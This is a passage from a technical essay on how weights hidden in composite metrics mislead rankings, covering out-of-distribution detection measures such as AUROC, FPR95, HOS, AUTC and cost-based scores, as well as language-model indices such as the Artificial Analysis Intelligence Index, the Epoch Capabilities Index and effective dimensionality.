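In all three studies, the damage appeared in measurements that the reward didn't contain, so changing the weights is a poor first fix. The damage was worst where raising the reward left less room for the omitted quality, as when extra words displaced the legal answer. But NoRD shows that omitted qualities can improve along with the measured ones, as the theory in the previous section allows.

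## Composite scores in out-of-distribution detection

A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal will label a photograph of a car as one of the ten. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those the model was trained to handle, so that a person or a safer fallback can deal with them. Rankings in this field can mislead even when nobody games them, because several standard measures contain weights that few users chose.

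An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it looks and flags those whose score reaches a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that many papers in the field use, reports two main measures. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar (in-distribution) inputs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and lower is better.

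Some papers define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of OOD inputs missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a hypothetical detector with an FPR95 of 46% under one definition and 80% under the other. Anyone who includes FPR95 in a composite should check that every value uses the same definition.

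The classifier must label the inputs that the detector accepts, so its accuracy on familiar inputs matters too. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and accuracy on familiar inputs is 76%, a system with no detector mislabels about 238 familiar inputs and accepts all 10 OOD ones.

OpenOOD divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD data. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, such as birds and trucks, the near sets also show single objects, while the far sets contain digits, textures and scenery. This division is ambiguous for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) instead measures distances with CLIP, a model that relates images to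 text. For CIFAR-10, it puts the SVHN dataset of house numbers in a middle group, whereas OpenOOD counts it as far.

### FPR95 outweighs AUROC

Take an invented composite score:

S = 0.5 · AUROC + 0.3 · (1 − FPR95) + 0.2 · accuracy

| | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector P | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.792 |
| Detector Q | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.837 |

Q leads P by 0.045. AUROC contributes −0.015 to this difference and FPR95 contributes 0.060, so FPR95 decides the result even though AUROC has the largest nominal weight. With accuracy's weight fixed at 0.2, P wins only if AUROC's weight is above about 0.70, which leaves less than 0.10 for FPR95.

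Real detectors show the same pattern. *RankOOD* (2026) lists OpenOOD results for about 35 methods, including post-hoc methods, which add a detector to a trained classifier without changing its accuracy. Eleven of the post-hoc methods have an AUROC above 85% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Their AUROCs range from 86.9% to 90.6%, and their FPR95s from 34.0% to 66.6%. In the invented score, FPR95 would account for 86% of the variance between these eleven methods and AUROC for 14%. The two measures are also correlated at −0.87 across the eleven, so the score largely counts the same ability twice.

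### A weight that shrinks with every new class

The clearest published case of a bad weighting comes from a neighbouring task, open-set domain adaptation. A classifier learns from one kind of picture, such as product photographs, and must then label another kind, such as clip art, while rejecting objects from classes it has never seen. Researchers used to summarise performance with OS, which treats "unknown" as one more class:

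OS = C/(C + 1) · OS* + 1/(C + 1) · UNK

C is the number of known classes, OS* is the average accuracy on them, and UNK is the share of unknown objects that the model rejects. Bucci, Loghmani and Tommasi (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Image Rotation for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, consider a model with perfect accuracy on 10 known classes that never rejects anything. It is useless for the open-set part of the task, but its OS is 10/11 · 100 = 90.9%. The problem gets worse with more classes:

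| Known classes | Weight of UNK | OS of a perfect classifier that never rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 25 | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

One point of accuracy on the known classes makes up for C points of rejection. Bucci and colleagues therefore propose HOS, the harmonic mean of the two parts:

HOS = 2 · OS* · UNK / (OS* + UNK)

The model that never rejects gets an HOS of 0, however many classes there are. So does a model that rejects everything.

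This also happens with real methods. Bucci and colleagues tested several on Office-Home, a dataset with 25 known and 40 unknown classes. These are three of the results, with OS calculated from the published averages:

| Method | OS* | UNK | OS | HOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAN | 75.2 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 0.1 |
| OSBP | 64.1 | 66.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 |
| ROS | 61.6 | 72.4 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

UAN almost never rejects anything, yet it leads by eight points under OS and comes last under HOS. Bucci and colleagues' own method, ROS, leads under HOS.

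OS is the share of decisions a model would get right if unknown objects made up one input in C + 1, or one in 26 here, and the known classes were equally common. Unknowns are far more common in the Office-Home test. If all 65 classes were equally common, 62% of the images would be unknown, and UAN would be right on 29% of all images and ROS on 68%. The two models are equally accurate when about 16% of inputs are unknown. A user who meets one unknown object in 100 and considers all errors equally bad should therefore prefer UAN, even though its HOS is almost zero. HOS is better than OS for checking that a model can both classify known objects and reject unknown ones, but it doesn't show which model will make fewer mistakes in use.

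Researchers still use HOS, often calling it the H-score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report it alongside accuracy and OSCR in *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*. They object that HOS needs a hand-set rejection threshold, which may not suit a new kind of image. OSCR covers all thresholds and, unlike AUROC, counts a familiar input as a success only if the model also labels it correctly. A badly placed threshold would explain why, on one of their benchmarks, the method SWAD has the lowest H-score of 12 methods (71.6) but the fourth-highest OSCR of the 11 with a result (82.2).

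### Weights hidden in an average

Detection error is the average of the share of OOD inputs missed and the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that this average assumes equal numbers of OOD and familiar inputs. Some papers report detection error at the threshold that minimizes it, and others at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. At the 95% threshold, detection error equals 0.025 + 0.5 · FPR95, so it ranks detectors exactly as FPR95 does.

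Detector Q gets 0.15 at that threshold. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, the actual error rate is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.248, because nearly all the errors are false alarms. A detector that never flags anything would have an error rate of 0.01.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), another common measure, has a built-in assumption about how common OOD inputs are, which comes from their share of the test set. With OOD inputs as the positive class, a detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR equal to that share. OpenOOD's ImageNet test uses 45,000 familiar images. Its two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, have 49,000 and 5,879 images, so random guessing gives an AUPR of about 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO.

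Averages over test sets contain weights as well. OpenOOD has two near and four far sets for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. It reports the two groups separately, but a plain average over all six sets would give far-OOD data two thirds of the weight. That can change the order of methods, as these AUROCs from *RankOOD* show:

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Average of the two groups | Average of the six sets |
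|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 81.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| MSP | 80.3 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.6 |
| G-ODIN | 77.2 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| VIM | 75.0 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 79.5 |

MSP uses the classifier's highest class probability as a measure of familiarity. It beats VIM by 5.3 points on near-OOD data and loses by 3.9 on far-OOD data, so their weighted averages are equal when near-OOD data has a weight of about 0.43. MSP wins if the two groups are weighted equally, but VIM wins if each of the six datasets has the same weight. G-ODIN has the highest far-OOD AUROC of all the methods listed for CIFAR-100, but MSP and GEN both beat it on near-OOD data.

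On ImageNet-200, a smaller version of the ImageNet benchmark, MSP ranks third of 22 post-hoc methods on near-OOD data and thirteenth on far-OOD data. ASH ranks eighth on near-OOD data and first on far-OOD data.

The choice of test sets matters for the same reason. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared methods on 16 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets, and no method beat another on all 16. The Mahalanobis method, which measures an input's distance from the training classes, beat the ODIN method on 12 pairs. Someone who tested only the other four would have reached the opposite conclusion. With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis won on only three pairs.

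They also built two small artificial datasets to show that this doesn't depend on implementation details. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the in-distribution points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, while a distance method gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary and to some stray in-distribution points, and the distance method gets 32.5% while MSP gets 100%. No average can show which method is better in general, so the weights on the test sets should reflect the OOD inputs that users expect.

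### AUTC and the rescaling problem

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's outputs. A detector that gives familiar inputs 0.49 and OOD inputs 0.51 gets the same perfect score as one that gives them 0 and 1. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that the second is safer in practice because many thresholds would work. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to reward this separation:

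AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2

AUFPR is the area under the curve that shows the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as OOD at each threshold from 0 to 1. AUFNR is the area under the matching curve for the share of OOD inputs missed. Lower is better for both, and a detector that guesses gets 0.5 on each.

Both areas have a simple form. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average output on familiar inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the average output on OOD inputs. So

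AUTC = (1 + average on familiar inputs − average on OOD inputs) / 2

Suppose a detector gives every familiar input 0.4 and every OOD input 0.6. Its AUTC is (1 + 0.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.40. Now replace each output s by

s¹⁰ / (s¹⁰ + (1 − s)¹⁰)

This function increases with s, so it preserves the order of the outputs. It turns 0.4 into 0.017 and 0.6 into 0.983, and AUTC falls to 0.017. Yet the detector can make the same decisions as before, because every old threshold has a new one that flags the same inputs.

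By rescaling a detector's scores, a developer can bring its AUTC close to its lowest detection error, but not below it, without improving the detector. Detection error at a given threshold is the average of the two error shares, and AUTC is the average detection error over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Rescaling changes how much of that range each decision rule occupies, and a steep enough function gives nearly the whole range to the rule with the lowest detection error.

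Rescaling could reverse one of the published comparisons. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN and another detector, SNGP, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, ODIN has the better AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%) but the worse AUTC (33.6% against 26.4%). At one threshold, both of ODIN's error shares are 4.7%, so rescaling could lower its AUTC to about that level. SNGP's published error shares imply that rescaling could not lower its AUTC below about 5.8%.

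Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to transformations of the outputs and gives both kinds of error equal weight. Their advice on thresholds is more useful than the measure. Benchmarks often let the threshold differ between test sets, but a deployed system needs one threshold for all its inputs. When ODIN's threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, it misses 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of SVHN. A threshold fitted to SVHN would miss only 18.5% of it, but would also wrongly flag 18.5% of familiar images.

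### A harmonic mean of harmonic means

The BRAVO challenge tested software that labels every pixel of a street scene, including scenes with bad weather or unexpected objects. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, ranked entries by an index with two levels. The semantic score is the harmonic mean of six measures on ordinary pixels. One of these is mIoU, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones, and the other five measure how well the software's confidence matches its correctness. The OOD score is the harmonic mean of AUROC, AUPR and 1 − FPR95 on pixels that show unknown objects. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two scores. For the winner, which scored 69.8 and 88.1, it is

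2 × 69.8 × 88.1 / (69.8 + 88.1) = 77.9

The semantic score has six components and the OOD score has three, so each OOD measure counts twice as much as each semantic one when all the values are equal. mIoU has a nominal weight of only a twelfth.

The values are far from equal, though, and a harmonic mean is most sensitive to the lowest. The winner's lowest value is AUPR-Error, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrongly labelled pixels. Its AUPR-Error is 40.0 and its mIoU is 76.7, so a small gain in AUPR-Error raises the harmonic mean (76.7/40.0)² = 3.7 times as much as the same gain in mIoU. AUPR-Error also tends to be lower for more accurate models, possibly just because their errors are rarer and harder to find. For example, the largest version of the winning design scores 11.1 points higher than the smallest on mIoU but 5.8 lower on AUPR-Error, and its semantic score is only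 0.9 points higher.

The winning team also tried the Mask2Former decoder, which had the best mIoU (78.2) and the best OOD score (92.1) of the versions they compared. Its AUPR-Error was 23.2, which helped lower its semantic score to 49.7 and its index to 64.5. The winning entry would lead this version by about 2 points instead of 13 if both levels of the index used arithmetic means. Poor confidence estimates are a fault in driving software, so the large penalty is defensible. But someone who plans to recalibrate the confidence values would learn more from the component scores.

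### One score for detection and classification

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that a single test should measure both OOD detection and accuracy. Their system scores each input on how familiar it looks and how likely its predicted label is to be right, and accepts the prediction only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The goal is to accept familiar inputs with correct labels and reject everything else.

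Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts with the right label. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (all acceptances + all familiar inputs)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. DS-AURC is the area under a curve, and lower is better. For each share of familiar inputs accepted, the curve shows the lowest proportion of misclassified or OOD inputs among all accepted inputs that any pair of thresholds achieves.

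In their main example, Li and colleagues compare two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, one with the standard cross-entropy loss and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix gives slightly higher accuracy (77.8% against 77.3%) and, with a familiarity measure called KLM, detects MNIST digits better, but its confidence predicts its mistakes less well. Both joint measures favour cross-entropy, and Li and colleagues conclude that it works better overall.

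Their fuller results make this conclusion depend on the familiarity measure. These are the DS-F1 values, in percent:

| Familiarity measure | Near-OOD, cross-entropy | Near-OOD, CutMix | Far-OOD, cross-entropy | Far-OOD, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | 67.4 | 66.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| KNN | 67.7 | 66.6 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenMax | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.1 | 60.8 |

Cross-entropy wins on near-OOD data every time, but CutMix wins on far-OOD data with KNN or OpenMax. DS-AURC gives the same winner in all six comparisons.

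Li and colleagues also report that two thresholds consistently beat one. This is partly true by definition, because the search for the best pair includes every single threshold. A fairer test sets the thresholds on other data, which they did for one classifier by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and testing on MNIST. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single threshold. When thresholds were chosen on the test data, as DS-F1 allows, the figures were 31.9% and 30.3%. Two thresholds did better in both cases, but DS-F1 was about six points higher than the F1 a user could have achieved.

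### What the joint measures assume about OOD inputs

Both joint measures use the raw number of accepted OOD inputs, so they depend on how many OOD inputs the test contains. Suppose two systems have fixed thresholds. System X accepts and correctly labels 74% of familiar inputs, accepts but mislabels 16%, and accepts 40% of OOD inputs. System Y accepts fewer inputs, with corresponding rates of 66%, 10% and 10%.

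| Share of inputs that are OOD | F1 of X | F1 of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The order reverses at about 20%. Choosing new thresholds for each share would change these numbers but wouldn't remove the dependence.

Published tests can have a far higher share of OOD inputs than most deployed classifiers see. A system that accepts everything has an F1 of 2 × accuracy / (2 + r), where r is the number of OOD inputs per familiar input, and the best F1 over all thresholds can't be lower than that. In the MNIST test, the best F1 with a single threshold on the classifier's confidence was only 27.2%. The classifier's accuracy was around 77%, so r must have been at least 3.7, and more than three quarters of the test images were digits, the OOD inputs.

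This may also explain why, with MSP, DS-F1 on CIFAR-100 is ten points lower for far-OOD data than for near-OOD data, although the AUROCs differ by only 2.5 points. Larger far-OOD sets would produce such a gap without any difference in the detector. Weighting the OOD inputs so that together they count for the share that users expect would fix this.

### A score that states the costs

Each of these measures contains an assumption about how common OOD inputs are or how bad each error is. It is better to state both openly. Let π be the expected share of OOD inputs. The expected cost per input is then

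π · c_miss · M + (1 − π) · (c_wrong · W + c_flag · R)

M is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts. W is the share of familiar inputs that it accepts with a wrong label, and R is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Each c is how much worse one such error is than handling the input correctly. W already accounts for accuracy, so accuracy needs no separate weight.

Now return to detectors P and Q, and suppose that each has two usable thresholds:

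| | Familiar inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| P, strict | 2% | 93% |
| P, loose | 45% | 95% |
| Q, strict | 5% | 75% |
| Q, loose | 25% | 95% |

These values fit the AUROCs and FPR95s given earlier. P has a bad FPR95 only because its last two points of detection are so expensive. Let an unnecessary review of a familiar input cost 1, a wrong label 2 and an accepted OOD input 50, and suppose that flags fall equally often on rightly and wrongly labelled images. With 1% OOD inputs, P's strict threshold costs

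990 × (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.24 × 2) + 10 × 0.07 × 50 ≈ 520

per 1,000 inputs. The table gives each detector its cheaper threshold:

| OOD share | P | Q | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 520 | 626 | 990 |
| 5% | 641 | 705 | 950 |
| 12% | 852 | 837 | 880 |
| 20% | 1,071 | 988 | 800 |

Q easily won the invented composite, but it has the lowest cost only when the OOD share is between about 10.7% and 13.5%. Below that range P has a lower cost, and above it sending every image to a reviewer has the lowest. Accuracy also affects cost far more than its weight of 0.2 suggests. With 1% OOD inputs, raising Q's accuracy from 76% to 82% would cut its cost to 513, slightly below P's, but would add only 0.012 to its composite score.

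To choose such a score, the designer should start with what happens to a flagged input, because that determines how much harm a false alarm does. The designer can then judge the harm of other errors relative to a false alarm by asking about trades, as when setting weights. For example, the designer can ask how many unnecessary reviews are worth accepting to avoid one missed OOD input.

The designer should estimate the expected OOD share from real inputs. If 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs are OOD, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the designer should calculate the score across that range. The sample also shows which kinds of OOD input occur, which is a better basis for weighting near and far test sets than how many of each are available. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the sample, the designer should test it separately and consider a gate.

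The thresholds must come from validation data. For this purpose, Zhang and colleagues reserve OOD images from classes that don't appear in the test set. The final comparison should include a system that flags everything and one that flags nothing. If the system with the lowest cost changes within the plausible range of shares and costs, the designer should report the values at which it changes instead of naming one winner.

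A public benchmark can't do all this, because its users have different costs. It can publish M, W and R for each test set at a range of thresholds, so that users can put in their own numbers. AUROC and FPR95 remain useful for a first look, but neither is enough to calculate these costs.

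## Composite indices of language models

A public index of language models has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a law firm, a programmer and a physicist may all consult the same number. One of the two main current indices deals with this by fixing its weights in advance, and the other by estimating each model's level from whatever test results are available for it.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

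Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories:

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Private | What earns points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Yes | Business documents, rated by Elo |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Yes | Goals met in office software, or 0 for breaking a rule |
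| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | No | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Yes | Code changes fit to merge, or 0 for failing a blocking check |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | No | Computing tasks that pass every check |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | No | Research tasks that pass every check |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | Yes | Correct answers to research-level physics problems |
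| General | AA-Omniscience | 10% + 5% | 3,000 | Yes | Correct answers (10%) and few invented ones (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | No | Correct answers to expert questions |

Eight of the tests already produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis rescales with fixed bounds as (Elo − 500)/2000. The highest rating at launch, 1812, became 0.656, and every extra 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index.

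Artificial Analysis freezes this Elo rating when it adds a model, so later entrants can't change older scores. But the published Elo keeps changing, so outsiders can't always reproduce a model's total. *AA Intelligence Index*, a page on Sebastian Raschka's website, rebuilds the category scores from the public figures and warns about this problem. Its scores for Mistral Large 4 are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. They average to the official 26.0, which is more than 5 points away from each of them.

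Several of the tests contain gates, but the index itself is a plain sum. A program that answered "I don't know" to every AA-Omniscience question would get nothing for accuracy but full marks for not inventing answers, which would add 5 points to its index score. An OpenAI model helps to grade four tests that carry 45% of the weight, so a bias in that model could affect all four. Much of that grading compares an answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room for favouritism than grading style would. AA-Briefcase divides its grading among models from three companies.

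At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57, GPT-6.1 Sol with 55 and Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Six models led at least one of the nine tests. Scores also depend on how long the models may work on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum effort setting and 35 at its lowest. That gap is wider than the gap between Opus and most of its rivals. The index gives no weight to cost, although Sol costs about an eighth as much per task as Opus.

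Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on September 1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2*, which uses version 4.3, lists it at 53. By November its successor led with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Someone comparing 66 with 65 would think that the best models had stopped improving. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time.

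### What the new tests and other weights change

The widely quoted gap between the leading model and the best open-weights model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, was 3 points under version 4.3 and is 12 points under version 5. The open-weights model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced that it would release the weights but had not yet done so.

Published component scores show where the 12 points come from. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kimi's FrontierCode score, and the other scores are from Artificial Analysis.

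| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | About 0.5 |

Tests carrying half of the weight account for nearly the whole gap between the two models. The models score about the same on the other half, give or take a point for rounding, and Kimi has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. All four tests in the table were new or revised in version 5. Version 5 also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Artificial Analysis rates Opus at 1866 and Kimi at 1856, a difference well within the margin of error.

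Private questions may have exposed models that had trained on public ones, but two of the four tests in the table are public, and they contribute more than half of the gap. The new tests may instead be harder in ways that separate these models. Either way, the 12-point deficit of open-weights models depends as much on the choice of tests as on the models.

The published scores also allow a direct test of the weights. Artificial Analysis gives both science scores for four leading models. Within the category, Terminal-Bench-Science counts for 60% and CritPt for 40%, so Opus has a science score of 0.6 × 59 + 0.4 × 61 = 59.8. Removing a quarter of that from its total of 58 leaves an average of 57.4 on the other three categories. The same calculation for all four models gives these totals:

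| Weight of science | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (official) | 58 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| 0% | 57.4 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 58.6 | 60.2 | 57.5 | 43.5 |

Opus leads by 3.6 points when science is excluded, and Astra leads by 1.6 when science has a weight of 50%. No other model changes rank, but Kimi's distance from the leader ranges from 8.9 to 16.7 points. Opus and Astra tie when science has a weight of about 35%. Because the published totals are whole numbers, the tie could fall anywhere from 25%, the official weight, to about 42%. Astra's CritPt score also comes from a lower effort setting than its total. If its CritPt score at maximum effort were 61 instead of 72, Astra would still lead narrowly with science at 50%.

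### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI avoids fixed weights altogether. According to *LLM Benchmarks*, a website that combines several indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to results on 37 benchmarks. This method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

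1 / (1 + exp(−a · (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Software finds the values that best fit all the available scores.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 2 and the same slope, a = 1. One model was tested only on the easier benchmark and scored 80%, so its capability is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Another was tested only on the harder one and scored 50%, so its capability is 2. A plain average would put the first model ahead. The comparison works only if enough other models were tested on both benchmarks to show how much harder the second is. The scale also needs two anchor models with assigned values, because shifting or stretching it would fit the data equally well.

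The benchmarks still have weights, but these now differ from model to model. If the software minimises squared errors, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to a · p · (1 − p), where a is the benchmark's steepness and p is the model's expected score. At equal steepness, a benchmark with an expected score of 50% has about five times the influence of one with an expected score of 95%. Saturated benchmarks therefore lose influence automatically, whereas the maintainers of a fixed-weight index have to remove them, as Artificial Analysis (2026) did with GPQA Diamond in September.

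As with Elo ratings, missing results are harmless only if they are missing for reasons unrelated to performance. The method also assumes one number can describe a model, so a model excellent at mathematics and poor at writing gets a capability score somewhere in between.

*LLM Benchmarks* combines the Epoch index with the Artificial Analysis index and two other measures. It gives the Epoch index a weight of 30% × (1 − width/range), where width is the width of the model's confidence interval and range is the spread of scores across models. This discounts uncertain estimates, but it also weights the measures differently for each model. If two models both scored 70 on the rescaled Epoch index and 60 on everything else, but the interval covered a fifth of the range for one and half of it for the other, their totals would be 62.4 and 61.5.

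### How many tests a suite amounts to

Whether a single number can describe language models depends partly on how much their test results agree. *BenchScope*, published in March 2026, measures this with effective dimensionality (ED), roughly the number of independent directions in which the models' results vary.

The calculation starts with a table of results, with a row for each test and a column for each model. Subtracting each row's average removes differences in difficulty. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives a set of singular values σ, whose squares are proportional to the variance along each principal component. The formula is

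ED = (Σ σ_i²)² / Σ σ_i⁴

If λ_i is the share of the variance along component i, ED equals 1/Σ λ_i². It is 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and K when K components share it equally.

*BenchScope* reports an ED of 1.66 for the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard's second version, based on 4,576 models. The first component accounts for 75.6% of the variance, which limits ED to at most 1/0.756² = 1.75. Across seven subgroups of models, ED stays between 1.49 and 2.20. MMLU-Pro and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) overlap most clearly, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so equal weighting gives a third of the total weight to what is nearly one measurement. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, whereas removing IFEval, which tests instruction following, changes it by 0.30.

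*BenchScope* divides ED by six and concludes that only 28% of the scores carry independent information. That is too harsh. For n tests with equal spreads and the same correlation r between every pair,

ED = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r²)

Six tests that all correlate at 0.7 with each other have an ED of 1.74, close to the leaderboard's. Yet any five of them would predict only 64% of the variance in the sixth. Some of the remaining 36% would be noise, but some could reflect a skill that matters to a particular user.

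The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to its ED. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 20 categories but an ED of 1.5, and MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects but an ED of 1.1. BigCodeBench, billed as a test of practical coding, has an ED of 29. However, pass-or-fail results inflate high ED values. Only about eight of BigCodeBench's components exceed what shuffled data would produce, and two or three reappear reliably when the models are split into halves. ED is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting skills.

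The leaderboard's ranking is less stable at the top than these correlations suggest. When weights were drawn at random, with all combinations equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights drawn were mostly close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of draws. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH.

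### A ceiling on what one number can track

When two tests disagree, no composite can track both closely. *BenchScope* proves this for a weighted sum of two tests, and a short argument extends it to any score.

Let s1 and s2 be results on two tests, standardised to a variance of 1, with correlation ρ. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ. For any score c, the correlation with s1 plus the correlation with s2 equals the correlation of c with that sum, multiplied by the sum's standard deviation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the two correlations add up to at most √(2 + 2ρ). The smaller of them is therefore at most half of that:

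√((1 + ρ) / 2)

Among 188 well-known models, MATH and MuSR, a reasoning test, have a correlation of −0.64, so a composite that weights their standardized scores equally has a correlation of √0.18 = 0.42 with each. No other weights raise both correlations. With twice as much weight on MATH, the correlation with MATH rises to 0.87 but the correlation with MuSR falls to −0.18, so models that do better on MuSR would tend to rank lower.

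The ceiling is a mathematical fact, but the correlation of −0.64 applies only to those 188 models. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation is about 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.87. *BenchScope* attributes the change in sign to model size, since large models tend to do better on both tests. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation across all the models is still 0.32 after controlling for it. How the 188 models were chosen probably matters too. If models become well known by being good at either test, those weak at both will be missing from the sample, and this alone can produce a negative correlation.

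### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can raise a model's rank without improving the model by testing many variants and publishing the one that scores highest. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, but here the unsuccessful variants stay private. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before releasing one, a documented case that *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses as its reference.

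If 27 variants are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring one will look about 2 points better than it is. But variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and an error they all share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the overestimate shrinks to about 2 · √(1 − ρ), which is 1.5 points when ρ is 0.46 and 0.6 points when it is 0.90.

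Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They assume the worst case for a false claim, in which every variant is exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best of k variants leads by more than m is then

average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k]

Scores here are in units of their standard error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two variants' scores have correlation ρ_w, and a variant's score has correlation ρ_b with the rival's. G is the part of the lead that all the variants share, and its variance is 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. The formula has a kth power because the variants' remaining errors are independent given G.

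A single model's lead has to exceed 1.64 standard errors to pass a 5% test, and the threshold rises to 2.90 for 27 independent attempts. Under the correlations Yang and Chen consider, 27 variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts, so the threshold is between 2.32 and 2.78. Because nobody outside the company knows the true correlation, Yang and Chen report the largest permissible number of variants for each possible value.

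They applied this to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, comparing each of 394 models with the one ranked just below it. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. In 391 cases the lead failed even the test for a single model, so the test couldn't tell the two models apart, regardless of any hidden selection. Hidden selection could matter only for the other three. The test no longer supports the claim to third place if the developer tried three or more variants.

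### Why the smallest test counts most

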